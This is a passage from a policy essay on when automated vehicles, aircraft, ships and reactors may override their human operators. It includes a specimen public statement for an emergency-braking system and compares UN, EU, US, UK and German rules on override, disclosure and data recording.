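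But the rules require that recording only if there is a collision. If a person takes over and the car hits nothing, no recording is required, although it could show whether the person or the car was right. The DMV has also dropped its reports of disengagements, which listed every time a test driver switched the automation off, including as a precaution. Companies now report the takeovers that follow a malfunction. The DMV says the old reports gave little insight into safety, and it has a point, since a nervous driver disengages more often than a relaxed one in the same car. Still, in the precautionary takeovers the driver distrusted a system that had detected no fault, and researchers would need those cases to learn whether the driver or the system is usually right.

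### A specimen public statement

The following statement covers one function, the automatic emergency brake of an imaginary car. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Automatic emergency braking, software version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| What it detects | Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the car's path, at speeds from 10 to 130 km/h. It may miss animals, fallen loads and vehicles crossing at an angle. It is less reliable in darkness, heavy rain and low sun. |
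| When it acts | It warns the driver 2.5 seconds before a predicted collision and brakes at 1.2 seconds. |
| What it does | It brakes fully. On a dry road it can avoid a stationary vehicle from up to about 55 km/h. From 80 km/h, the car would still hit the vehicle at about 42 km/h. |
| How to cancel it | Press the accelerator to the floor, or steer firmly away. The brake releases at once and stays off for that obstacle. |
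| If the sensors disagree | If only the camera or only the radar detects an obstacle, the car warns the driver and brakes lightly for up to one second. If a sensor is blocked or faulty, the function switches off and a light comes on. |
| False activations | 3 per million km (120 in 40 million km). Two led to a collision from behind. A driver covering 15,000 km a year can expect about one in 22 years. |
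| Missed activations | On a test track, it failed to brake for 2% of vehicles by day, 6% of pedestrians by day and 19% of pedestrians at night. On the road, it missed 6 collisions in 40 million km. |
| Why 1.2 seconds | In a year, braking 0.2 seconds earlier in 100,000 cars would spare an estimated 8 pedestrians and cyclists from injury, and injure an estimated 12 more people in cars. |
| What it records | For every activation or cancellation, the 15 seconds before and 5 seconds after: speed, distance to the obstacle, what each sensor detected, pedals, steering and software version. The owner can obtain a copy. |
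| Who may change the threshold | The manufacturer, after an independent review and with the regulator's approval. The owner can choose an earlier warning but cannot change when the car brakes. Earlier versions of this statement stay online. |

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. If a system starts braking when the time to collision with a stationary obstacle falls to 1.2 seconds, a car travelling at 55 km/h has about 18 metres in which to stop. It needs just under 18 metres if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. At 80 km/h, it has about 27 metres but needs 35. A driver who reads these distances will understand that automatic braking is no substitute for her own attention on a fast road, which the threshold alone would not tell her.

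The figure for missed activations on the road is probably the least reliable in the statement. If the system misses a stopped car and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash and perhaps no record, so the true number of misses is higher. Track tests help because the engineers know exactly when an obstacle was there. The row explaining the threshold is the most contentious, because pedestrians can see from it that the maker accepted 8 injuries among people outside the car to avoid 12 inside cars. Some makers would hate to publish that choice, even though they make it either way.

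A taxi passenger needs only the rows on what the car detects and how often it errs, which would fit on a card or a screen with a link to the full table. The regulator needs the full table and the safety case behind each row.

### Do explanations improve understanding, or only trust?

A statement like this could make people trust a car more without teaching them anything. To measure understanding, researchers can ask people what the car will do next or see whether they use it correctly. They usually measure trust by asking people to rate it on a questionnaire. A good explanation should lower trust when the system is unreliable.

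Information given before use seems to help people learn how an automated system works. In *User Education in Automated Driving* (2019), Yannick Forster and colleagues gave 24 people either a few generic facts about an automated driving system, its owner's manual, or an interactive tutorial. Those given the manual or the tutorial understood the system better and operated it better in a simulator. The study was small, and the researchers asked participants to study the material, which few owners do.

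People may also forget what they are told. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, then had them drive with it three times over six weeks (*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, 2013). One description was correct, one was idealised and left out potential problems, and one included problems that never occurred. People given the correct description did not lose trust when the limitations they had read about appeared, but unexpected failures did reduce trust. Participants also tended to forget limitations they never experienced. A driver who reads in January that her brake may miss a fallen load will probably not remember it in October, so the car ought to remind her. California requires buyers of automated cars to accept an agreement certifying that they understand all of the system's capabilities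 and restrictions. On this evidence, a signed agreement is a poor guide to what they will know a few months later.

Explanations during a journey have more mixed effects, and people do not always prefer the ones that help them most. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested messages for a car that brakes by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("the car is braking") drove badly. Those who heard only the reason ("obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the message most. Those who heard both drove most safely but liked the messages less.

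More recent experiments have mostly measured feelings and judgements. For *A transparency paradox?* (2025), Daniel Omeiza and colleagues put 39 people in an immersive driving simulator and varied how specific the car's explanations were. Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car recognised its surroundings accurately. When it made errors, the specific explanations revealed them, and passengers became more anxious. That anxiety is useful to someone who can take over from a car that misidentifies things, even though a maker might see it as a reason to keep explanations vague. It is less useful to a taxi passenger who has no controls, unless she can ask the car to stop.

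In *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), Robert Kaufman and colleagues varied the accuracy of a self-driving car's explanations but kept its driving the same. Their 232 participants rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors. Fluent explanations can presumably also make bad driving seem better, though the experiment didn't test that. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and colleagues found that people preferred explanations of the car's goals to explanations of what would have happened otherwise. This preference can help regulators and companies write clear explanations, but it doesn't show whether readers could then predict what the car will do.

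There is fair evidence that teaching people beforehand improves their understanding for a while, but much weaker evidence that explanations on the road do more than change how people feel. A regulator could therefore test the maker's statement by giving it to 200 drivers, describing ten situations, and asking whether the car will brake in each. If most of them expect the car to stop for a fallen ladder and it won't, the maker should rewrite the statement, even if the drivers found it reassuring.

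### Objections to publishing the rule

One objection is that many systems have no threshold to publish. A neural network that learned to brake from millions of examples may weigh thousands of features, and no line of its code sets a threshold such as 1.2 seconds.

The maker can still measure what the network does. Suppose engineers run 1,000 approaches towards a pedestrian dummy, and the car has braked by 2 seconds before impact in 1% of them, by 1.4 seconds in half, and by 1.1 seconds in 99%. A driver would learn nearly as much from those three numbers as from a fixed threshold. But they apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and the same network might react late to a person carrying a large umbrella. Designers can also constrain the learned part with a fixed rule, as Geisslinger and colleagues did by giving their planner an explicit maximum acceptable risk. The maximum is easy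 to publish, but it would mislead readers if the planner's neural network predicted collisions badly.

Makers also object that their rules are trade secrets, and Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has had some success with this argument in court. O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) recounts that Waymo applied to the DMV for a deployment permit in early 2021, marked parts of its application confidential, and learned in October that someone had requested it under the state's public records law. The DMV let Waymo redact what it considered secret, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*. Waymo then sued to keep the DMV from releasing the redacted parts and won a preliminary injunction. A spokesman told Gizmodo, in *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets*, that detailed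 information for regulators "is not always appropriate for sharing with the public".

He is partly right. A rival could save years of work by reading how Waymo's software plans a route through a junction. But the specimen statement describes only what the car does, and a competitor who buys the car can measure most of that on a test track, though this is harder with a taxi that the company never sells. Companies also claim secrecy for things that have little to do with engineering. MuckRock's *Rejected autonomous vehicle test permit applications* (2023) records that when the DMV released a permit application in response to a 2023 request, Pony.ai, another driverless car company, had claimed trade secrecy for details of its insurance. The state's utilities commission (CPUC), which also licenses driverless taxis, received so many requests for applications that it drafted *Resolution L-619*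 (2023) to deal with inadequate claims of confidentiality.

It would be reasonable to make the system's behaviour and error rates public and give the design details to the regulator or an outside reviewer, who must keep them secret. California already plans to bind its outside experts by contract, according to Covington. The public would have to trust the reviewer about the secret part, which is easier if the reviewer publishes its conclusions and the company didn't choose or pay the reviewer.

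A third worry is that people will exploit a rule once they know it. Adam Millard-Ball used game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) to argue that pedestrians will step out more freely in front of cars that they know will stop. Drivers might also cut in front of these cars. This could well happen, but secrecy would hardly prevent it, since people will learn that the cars stop by watching them. The specimen statement might discourage a few people from stepping out, because readers learn from it that a car braking from 80 km/h will still hit them.

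The objection is much stronger for the row on disagreeing sensors. Someone who wants to cause a crash would want to know exactly which pattern makes the camera falsely detect an obstacle, or how to blind the radar so that the brake switches off. The statement should tell drivers what the car does when its sensors disagree, because they may have to take over, but keep the methods of causing a disagreement in the confidential file.

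A software update can change the threshold overnight, as Hyundai's recall did for cars that braked earlier than drivers expected. The statement that an owner read when she bought the car will then be wrong. California requires a company to get approval for seven kinds of change, such as new areas, new types of road or a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher, but a different braking threshold isn't on the list. The company must tell owners that an update is available and how to get it, but not how the car will behave afterwards.

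One fix is to treat the statement as part of the software. Each version of the statement would have a number and a date. An update that changed the threshold could not take effect until the new statement was online and the car had shown the driver what had changed. Most updates would not change the statement, so drivers would not see a notice every week and learn to dismiss it. The recorder would store the version number with each activation. Investigators would need it because two identical cars in the same collision may have been following different rules.

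## What existing rules require and where they disagree

Beyond California, other countries and industries have their own rules, many written before anyone expected a machine to overrule its operator. The table compares some that are in force.

| | Who may overrule whom | When the machine may ignore the operator | What users must be told | What is recorded | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking in cars (UN Regulation 152) | The driver may interrupt the brake | Only until the driver interrupts it | That a collision is near, or that the system is off | Nothing under this regulation | A national approval authority, before sale |
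| EU speed assistance | The driver may exceed the limit | Never | The speed limit, and that she is exceeding it | Speed and braking around a crash | A national approval authority |
| Automated lane keeping (UN Regulation 157) | The driver's steering and braking normally prevail | When her input would cause an imminent collision | Whether the system is on, and when to take over | Handovers, emergency manoeuvres, suppressed driver inputs | A national approval authority, which also audits the design process |
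| Driverless vehicles in Germany | A remote supervisor may switch the vehicle off | When the supervisor's chosen manoeuvre would endanger people | How to operate the vehicle, with training for supervisors | Supervisors' interventions, accidents and near-accidents | The federal vehicle authority |
| Airliners in the US | The pilot has final authority in law | Wherever the regulator has approved a hard limit | Limits and procedures, through manuals and training | Flight data and cockpit sound | The FAA, and the NTSB after accidents |
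| Ships under the SOLAS treaty | The master's safety decisions prevail over the owner's | No general rule | No general rule | Voyage data, on larger ships | The flag state, and inspectors in port |
| Reactors in the US | The protection system prevails over the staff | Until the protective sequence is complete, with some exceptions | Which protections are running or bypassed | Most unplanned activations, including false ones | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

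Only the lane-keeping regulation specifically requires a record that the machine suppressed an operator's command, although an airliner's flight recorder usually stores enough data for investigators to work out whether this happened.

### The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic

Most European countries belong to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, but the United States does not. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times, and Article 13 also requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control. When cars began to brake and steer by themselves, it was unclear whether they complied. Under an amendment in force since March 2016, a system complies if it meets international technical regulations for vehicles, such as the UN's, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

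The convention requires an operator override only for systems that don't meet a technical regulation. If a regulation lets the car suppress the driver's command, the driver still counts as being in control. Since 2016, the convention has let the governments that vote on technical regulations decide whether drivers can always overrule the car.

A second amendment, Article 34 bis, has applied since July 2022. A vehicle using an automated driving system meets the requirement for a driver if the system complies with national technical rules and the vehicle's operation complies with national law. This holds only in the country whose rules apply, so a driverless lorry that is legal in one country could need a driver after crossing the border.

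### When a car may ignore its driver

UN vehicle regulations work through type approval, in which a national authority approves a model before the maker can sell it. Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans, and Regulation 131 covers trucks and buses. Under Regulation 152, the driver must be able to interrupt the braking with any "positive action" that shows she is aware of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or switching on the indicator. The maker chooses these actions and lists them for the testers.

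But drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. UN Regulation 175, in force since 2025, requires a car to limit its acceleration if the driver makes this mistake while standing still with an obstacle just ahead. It therefore treats a hard press on the accelerator as a sign of confusion, while the other regulation treats it as a sign of awareness. Both can be reasonable, because a driver parked a metre from a wall has few good reasons to accelerate hard. At higher speeds, though, a driver who panics and presses the accelerator can still cancel the braking that would have saved her.

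Regulation 157 goes further in letting a car ignore its driver. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself along a motorway at up to 130 kilometres an hour and the driver may stop watching the road. If she needs to take over, the car must give her at least ten seconds to do so before it starts to stop by itself. She can override the system by braking harder than it does or by steering past a threshold meant to exclude accidental nudges. However, the car may reduce or suppress any input that it detects would create an imminent risk of collision. For example, if she wakes suddenly and steers towards a motorcyclist, the wheel could have little effect.

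The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent if the car can't avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well below the maximum on a dry road. For a stationary obstacle, ignoring any delay in the brakes, the risk becomes imminent when the car is *v*²/10 metres away, where *v* is its speed in metres per second. The car would then hit the obstacle in *v*/10 seconds if it kept its speed.

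| Speed | Distance at which the risk becomes imminent | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 19 metres | 1.4 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 77 metres | 2.8 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 130 metres | 3.6 seconds |

This threshold, unlike a fixed time before impact, accounts for the longer distance a fast car needs to stop. It is a good example of a threshold that outsiders can check. But under the regulation the car "may" suppress the driver's input and does not have to. Two approved cars could therefore respond in opposite ways to the same swerve, and a buyer could not tell from the approval which kind she had bought.

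Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The driver must be able to override these systems, and they must check that the driver is paying attention. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what the systems can do. This last rule is sensible, since the motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. Some then trust it too much, while others distrust it and switch it off.

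These requirements may change. Amendments to Regulations 131, 152, 157 and 171 were on the agenda of the UN vehicle forum in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

### Speed assistance and emergency braking

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The system must alert the driver when she exceeds the speed limit, for instance with a sound or by pushing the accelerator back against her foot, but she must always be able to go faster. She can also switch it off, although it comes back on the next time she starts the car. This is a soft limit, even though speeding endangers other people and is already illegal. One reason for caution is that the car gets the limit from road signs or a digital map, and either can be wrong.

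The EU and the US have nearly opposite rules on switching off automatic emergency braking. EU rules let a driver switch it off through a sequence of actions, and require that she be able to override the brake while it is acting. The US standard, FMVSS 127, forbids a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off, except in police vehicles, and doesn't require any way for the driver to interrupt the braking. If a car brakes for shadows, a European driver can switch the system off on every trip, but an American driver has to get it repaired or rely on an override the maker chose to include.

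NHTSA adopted the standard in 2024. It requires cars to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and to brake for pedestrians by day and night. It also includes two tests for false activation, in which a car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked vehicles. The original deadline was September 2029, but the agency has since announced a two-year extension.

### The UN rules on automated driving systems

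The UN forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that there are two versions because the forum works under two treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation with similar requirements falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the US belongs.

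Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the members of the agreement it falls under object. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to do so. Under the 1998 agreement, governments must act before anything changes on their roads. Each signatory is expected to start bringing the text into national law, in whole or in part, and must tell the forum if it decides it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the US, China, the EU, Japan and Britain all backed the rules.

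GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the requirements for makers. A maker must have a safety management system, which is a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, submit a safety case, and keep monitoring the vehicles after they go on sale. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, the January 2026 draft set the benchmark as posing no unreasonable risk and performing at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

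A rule built around a safety case lets the maker decide much of how the system interprets risk, but the maker has to defend its choice to an authority. This suits a technology that no regulator could describe in detail, though two makers could defend quite different thresholds. The benchmark of a competent and careful driver helps little when a person and the system disagree, since the person may be such a driver.

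China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new models from July 2027 and to all new vehicles from July 2028. If the person who is supposed to take over doesn't, the system must be able to change lanes as part of bringing the vehicle to a state of minimal risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The US proposal to drop the brake pedal

Passengers in a driverless taxi with no controls cannot overrule it by braking. This design conflicts with a 1995 US standard, FMVSS 135, which requires a foot pedal for the main brake and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing both requirements for vehicles that only an automated driving system will ever drive. Automated vehicles that keep manual driving controls would still have to meet them, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake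 Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

NHTSA's proposed amendments to the federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles would require an onboard system that can apply the brakes, so a manufacturer couldn't rely entirely on signals from a remote control room. The brake warning light would also have to be visible from every seat, because NHTSA thinks passengers need it to decide whether to use the vehicle (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

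NHTSA's proposal would keep the required stopping distances the same. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), testers would measure from when the system sends the electronic command instead of when a foot presses the pedal. Both methods test the brakes but not how long the driver or computer takes to decide, so a car programmed to wait a second before braking, as Uber's was in Arizona, could still pass. NHTSA acknowledges that the proposal doesn't cover whether a vehicle brakes when it should.

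The agency considers a pedal hazardous because a passenger could press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the automated system. A child travelling alone or a drunk passenger might stop the car in the fast lane of a motorway. A trained driver would check behind before braking hard, but the passenger may not have been watching the road.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* reports that NHTSA still expects passengers to have some way to tell the vehicle to stop, though it thinks the method will vary by manufacturer. Pressing a stop button would be a request to pull over rather than a command like pressing a brake pedal, and the system would determine where and how soon to stop. In a footnote, NHTSA says it is "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should direct a stop or how the vehicle should respond. Until it has written performance standards, it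 plans to deal with problems by investigating defects.

Several groups replied that NHTSA is acting in the wrong order. AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle and law enforcement administrators in the US and Canada, wants manual brake controls to remain and to take priority in an emergency. It also asks NHTSA to specify how the stop control and the on-board system will work together before it lets makers remove the pedal. In *TTD Urges NHTSA to Withdraw Proposed Rule That Would Remove Brake Requirements* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, asks NHTSA to withdraw the proposed rule. It cites a letter NHTSA sent to developers in July 2026 about driverless vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. "There needs to be a mechanism to say, 'I want off of this ride,'" Shaun Kildare of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety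 told Axios in *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026).

NHTSA has the stronger argument about the pedal, at least for passengers who aren't watching the road. But its reason for removing the pedal doesn't justify stop buttons that differ between makers. A frightened passenger, or a firefighter who has never seen the model before, shouldn't have to search for one. AVSC (2020), a best-practice guide from the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, argued that passengers should have some way to intervene in what they see as an emergency, but conceded that the industry had not agreed how much control they should have. It urged an emergency stop, a call function or both in every fleet vehicle of this kind. The consortium's director compared these to the buttons in a lift, according to ANSI (2020). The comparison supports a standard button, but a lift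 can stop safely almost anywhere in its shaft, whereas a car might stop somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing.

A simple requirement would address most of the concerns on both sides. Each vehicle could have a clearly marked stop control within reach of every seat. When someone used it, the vehicle would have to stop at the first safe place or explain aloud why it was continuing. Firefighters would need something else as well, because they often have to move a stationary vehicle or keep it from driving off, and a brake pedal would do little to help them move it.

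NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by 30 days, and it closed on 26 August 2026. Makers need an exemption until a final rule takes effect. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, received one on 30 July for 2,500 vehicles over two years, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. NHTSA is also preparing a first notice on minimum performance standards for automated driving, Mondaq reports.

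On the day it proposed dropping the pedal requirement, NHTSA withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies would have reported on their vehicles, with some public disclosure, in return for possible exemptions from safety standards. The agency said few companies would have joined. The National Safety Council had asked it to make the programme compulsory.

The US also differs from most other countries in how it checks vehicles. American manufacturers certify their own, and NHTSA investigates and orders recalls if something goes wrong. Most other countries use type approval, which requires an authority to approve a vehicle model before it can be sold. Approval tests can catch a bad threshold before it hurts anyone, but only if they include the situation in which it fails. Recalls can draw on evidence from millions of real journeys, including some in which people were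 injured.

### British liability and German dilemmas

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" while an authorised system is driving, and can't be prosecuted for driving offences such as speeding or running a red light. She is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. It commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

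The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation separately. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, and they don't have to prove a software defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The immunity gives the user-in-charge a reason not to correct the car, as Awad and colleagues feared. Suppose she sees that the car hasn't detected a pedestrian, takes the wheel and hits a cyclist. She was driving at that moment, so a court could judge her as a driver, though it should take account of the emergency. If she had done nothing and the car had hit the pedestrian, she would have been immune. Parliament could reduce this problem by protecting a user who reasonably intervenes to prevent harm.

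The Act doesn't specify how safe the cars must be. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make roads safer overall. The government collected evidence on the principles between June and September 2025 to help it draft and consult on them, and it plans to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. Much of the argument about who may bear how much risk therefore depends on this statement, which the Act only outlines.

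Amendments to Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, require a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If lives are at risk whatever it does, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. These rules put into law part of what the German ethics commission recommended. They wouldn't settle the earlier choice between manoeuvres A and B, because both endanger people and the statute gives no formula for dividing risk between a passenger and a pedestrian.

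The German law is more precise about conflicts between the vehicle and its remote supervisor. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it stops in a state of minimal risk and proposes possible manoeuvres, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van. The supervisor may approve one or specify another, but the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone. The supervisor can also switch the vehicle off at any time, which brings it to a safe stop. Both the vehicle and the supervisor can therefore block a risky manoeuvre, which works well on roads where stopping is usually safe.

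Germany requires the vehicle to store data when a supervisor intervenes, when it swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, and when there is an accident or near-accident. California requires a 30-second sensor recording only when there is a collision, so the German records should be more useful for finding out whether the human or the system was right.

### Aircraft, ships and reactors

US law gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and the right to break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. Her decisions override other people's, but the law doesn't require the flight computers to carry out her commands, and the FAA has approved Airbus's hard limits under it. The captain of Flight 1549 had full legal authority, but the flight computers kept the nose from rising as far as he commanded. The rule that pilots follow TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, over the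 air traffic controller doesn't bind the flight computers either.

The international SOLAS treaty on safety at sea forbids the owner, the charterer "or any other person" to prevent a ship's master from carrying out a decision that he judges necessary for safety of life or for protecting the sea. Software isn't a person, but an owner who installs a navigation system that blocks sharp turns has arguably restricted the master's decision months before he needs to turn sharply to avoid a fishing boat. A court could read the treaty that way, though the rule was written to address commercial pressure, such as an owner telling a master to sail into a storm.

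The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been writing a code for autonomous ships. The countries working on it agreed that every such ship must have a human master, who need not be aboard but must be able to intervene when necessary. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and to have a mandatory one take effect in January 2032. If the satellite link fails, a master on shore might still have legal authority over the ship but be unable to use it, so the ship also needs a rule for what it does on its own.

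Reactor protection systems temporarily take priority over human operators. US regulations incorporate an engineering standard, IEEE 603, which requires a protective action to run to completion once a person or a computer has started it. If the control rods start to drop into the core, for example, nobody should be able to stop them halfway because an alarm has cleared. After the action is complete, the staff must deliberately return the system to normal.

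The standard still allows designers to provide for deliberate intervention, because some protective equipment can do harm if it runs too long. Operators therefore keep some control over emergency cooling, such as the pumps at Three Mile Island. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, a protection system must prevent operator actions that could make it ineffective, but must not counteract correct operator actions in an accident. The designer still has to find a way for the system to distinguish between these actions.

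### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to a general legal right to override a machine. People overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or similar means. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

The Act has been in force since August 2024, but Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, trains, ships' equipment or drones. Article 2 leaves these to their own safety laws, and other articles require the European Commission to take the human-oversight requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI in those products. The Act amends the EU's aviation safety law in the same way, so Article 14 can influence future rules for airliners. This duty is weak, because the Commission could consider a stop button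 for airliners and reasonably reject it on the grounds that a plane can't halt safely in mid-air. Article 14 can apply directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, so people who supervise a city's traffic lights may get its protection before people in cars do.

### What a common rule would have to contain

Nearly all existing rules keep some human in authority, and most let the machine overrule a person in at least one situation where the person is likely to act too late or make things worse. They differ mainly in how precisely they describe that situation and in what they require afterwards. A common rule would need to fill the gaps that recur across sectors.

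1. It would name who has final authority in each situation. "The human" isn't enough when a driverless taxi has a passenger, a remote supervisor and perhaps a police officer at the window, all asking for different things.
2. It would state the trigger threshold in measurable terms, and whether the machine must act or merely may. Regulation 157 does the first well but leaves the second to the maker, so drivers can't know what an approved car will do.
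3. There would be a way to cancel the machine's action, with a description of what happens next. If a maker wanted to leave this out, it would have to show that cancelling usually makes the outcome worse. The F-16 test team had that kind of evidence when it stopped pilots from rolling the aircraft during a recovery.
4. The maker would have to state what the machine does when its sensors disagree or its readings are implausible. MCAS met its own condition for acting on both fatal flights, but the reading was false.
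5. Operators would learn all this before using the machine, and again whenever an update changed it. Passengers need less, but should at least know how to ask for a stop. Boeing's silence about MCAS is reason enough for this item.
6. The machine would record every conflict, including those that ended harmlessly. German near-accident records and American reports of false reactor activations show that regulators can require this. Without such records, nobody can find out how often each side is right.
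7. Someone independent would check the threshold before release and have the power to reopen it later. Tests can't include every situation, and a public rule can be wrong too, as at Nagoya.
8. Liability would follow authority. If the machine refuses a command, whoever set its threshold should answer for the refusal, and an operator who reasonably intervenes shouldn't be worse off in law than one who did nothing. The rule would also have to cover the seconds around a handover, when both may have made mistakes.

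The best objection to a single rule is that these industries have no safe action in common. A train can nearly always stop safely, and a car usually can, but an airliner has to keep flying, a ship without power may drift onto rocks, and a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. Their operators also differ greatly in training. A rule specific enough to help with cars could be dangerous in aircraft, and one that fit both might be too vague to settle any case.

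This is a convincing reason not to set one threshold for all sectors, or one answer to who should prevail. It is a much weaker objection to the list above, which would require each sector to answer the same questions and publish its answers, even if they differed. For example, a railway could answer that its driver may never release the brake early, and an aircraft maker that its pilot can always disconnect the autopilot.

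The duties would still have to vary with the number of activations. A nuclear plant can report each of its few unplanned activations, but 10 million cars that each braked automatically once a year would produce 10 million records, too many to review. Carmakers could store all the records in the vehicles and send investigators a random sample, along with every case in which the driver tried to override the braking.
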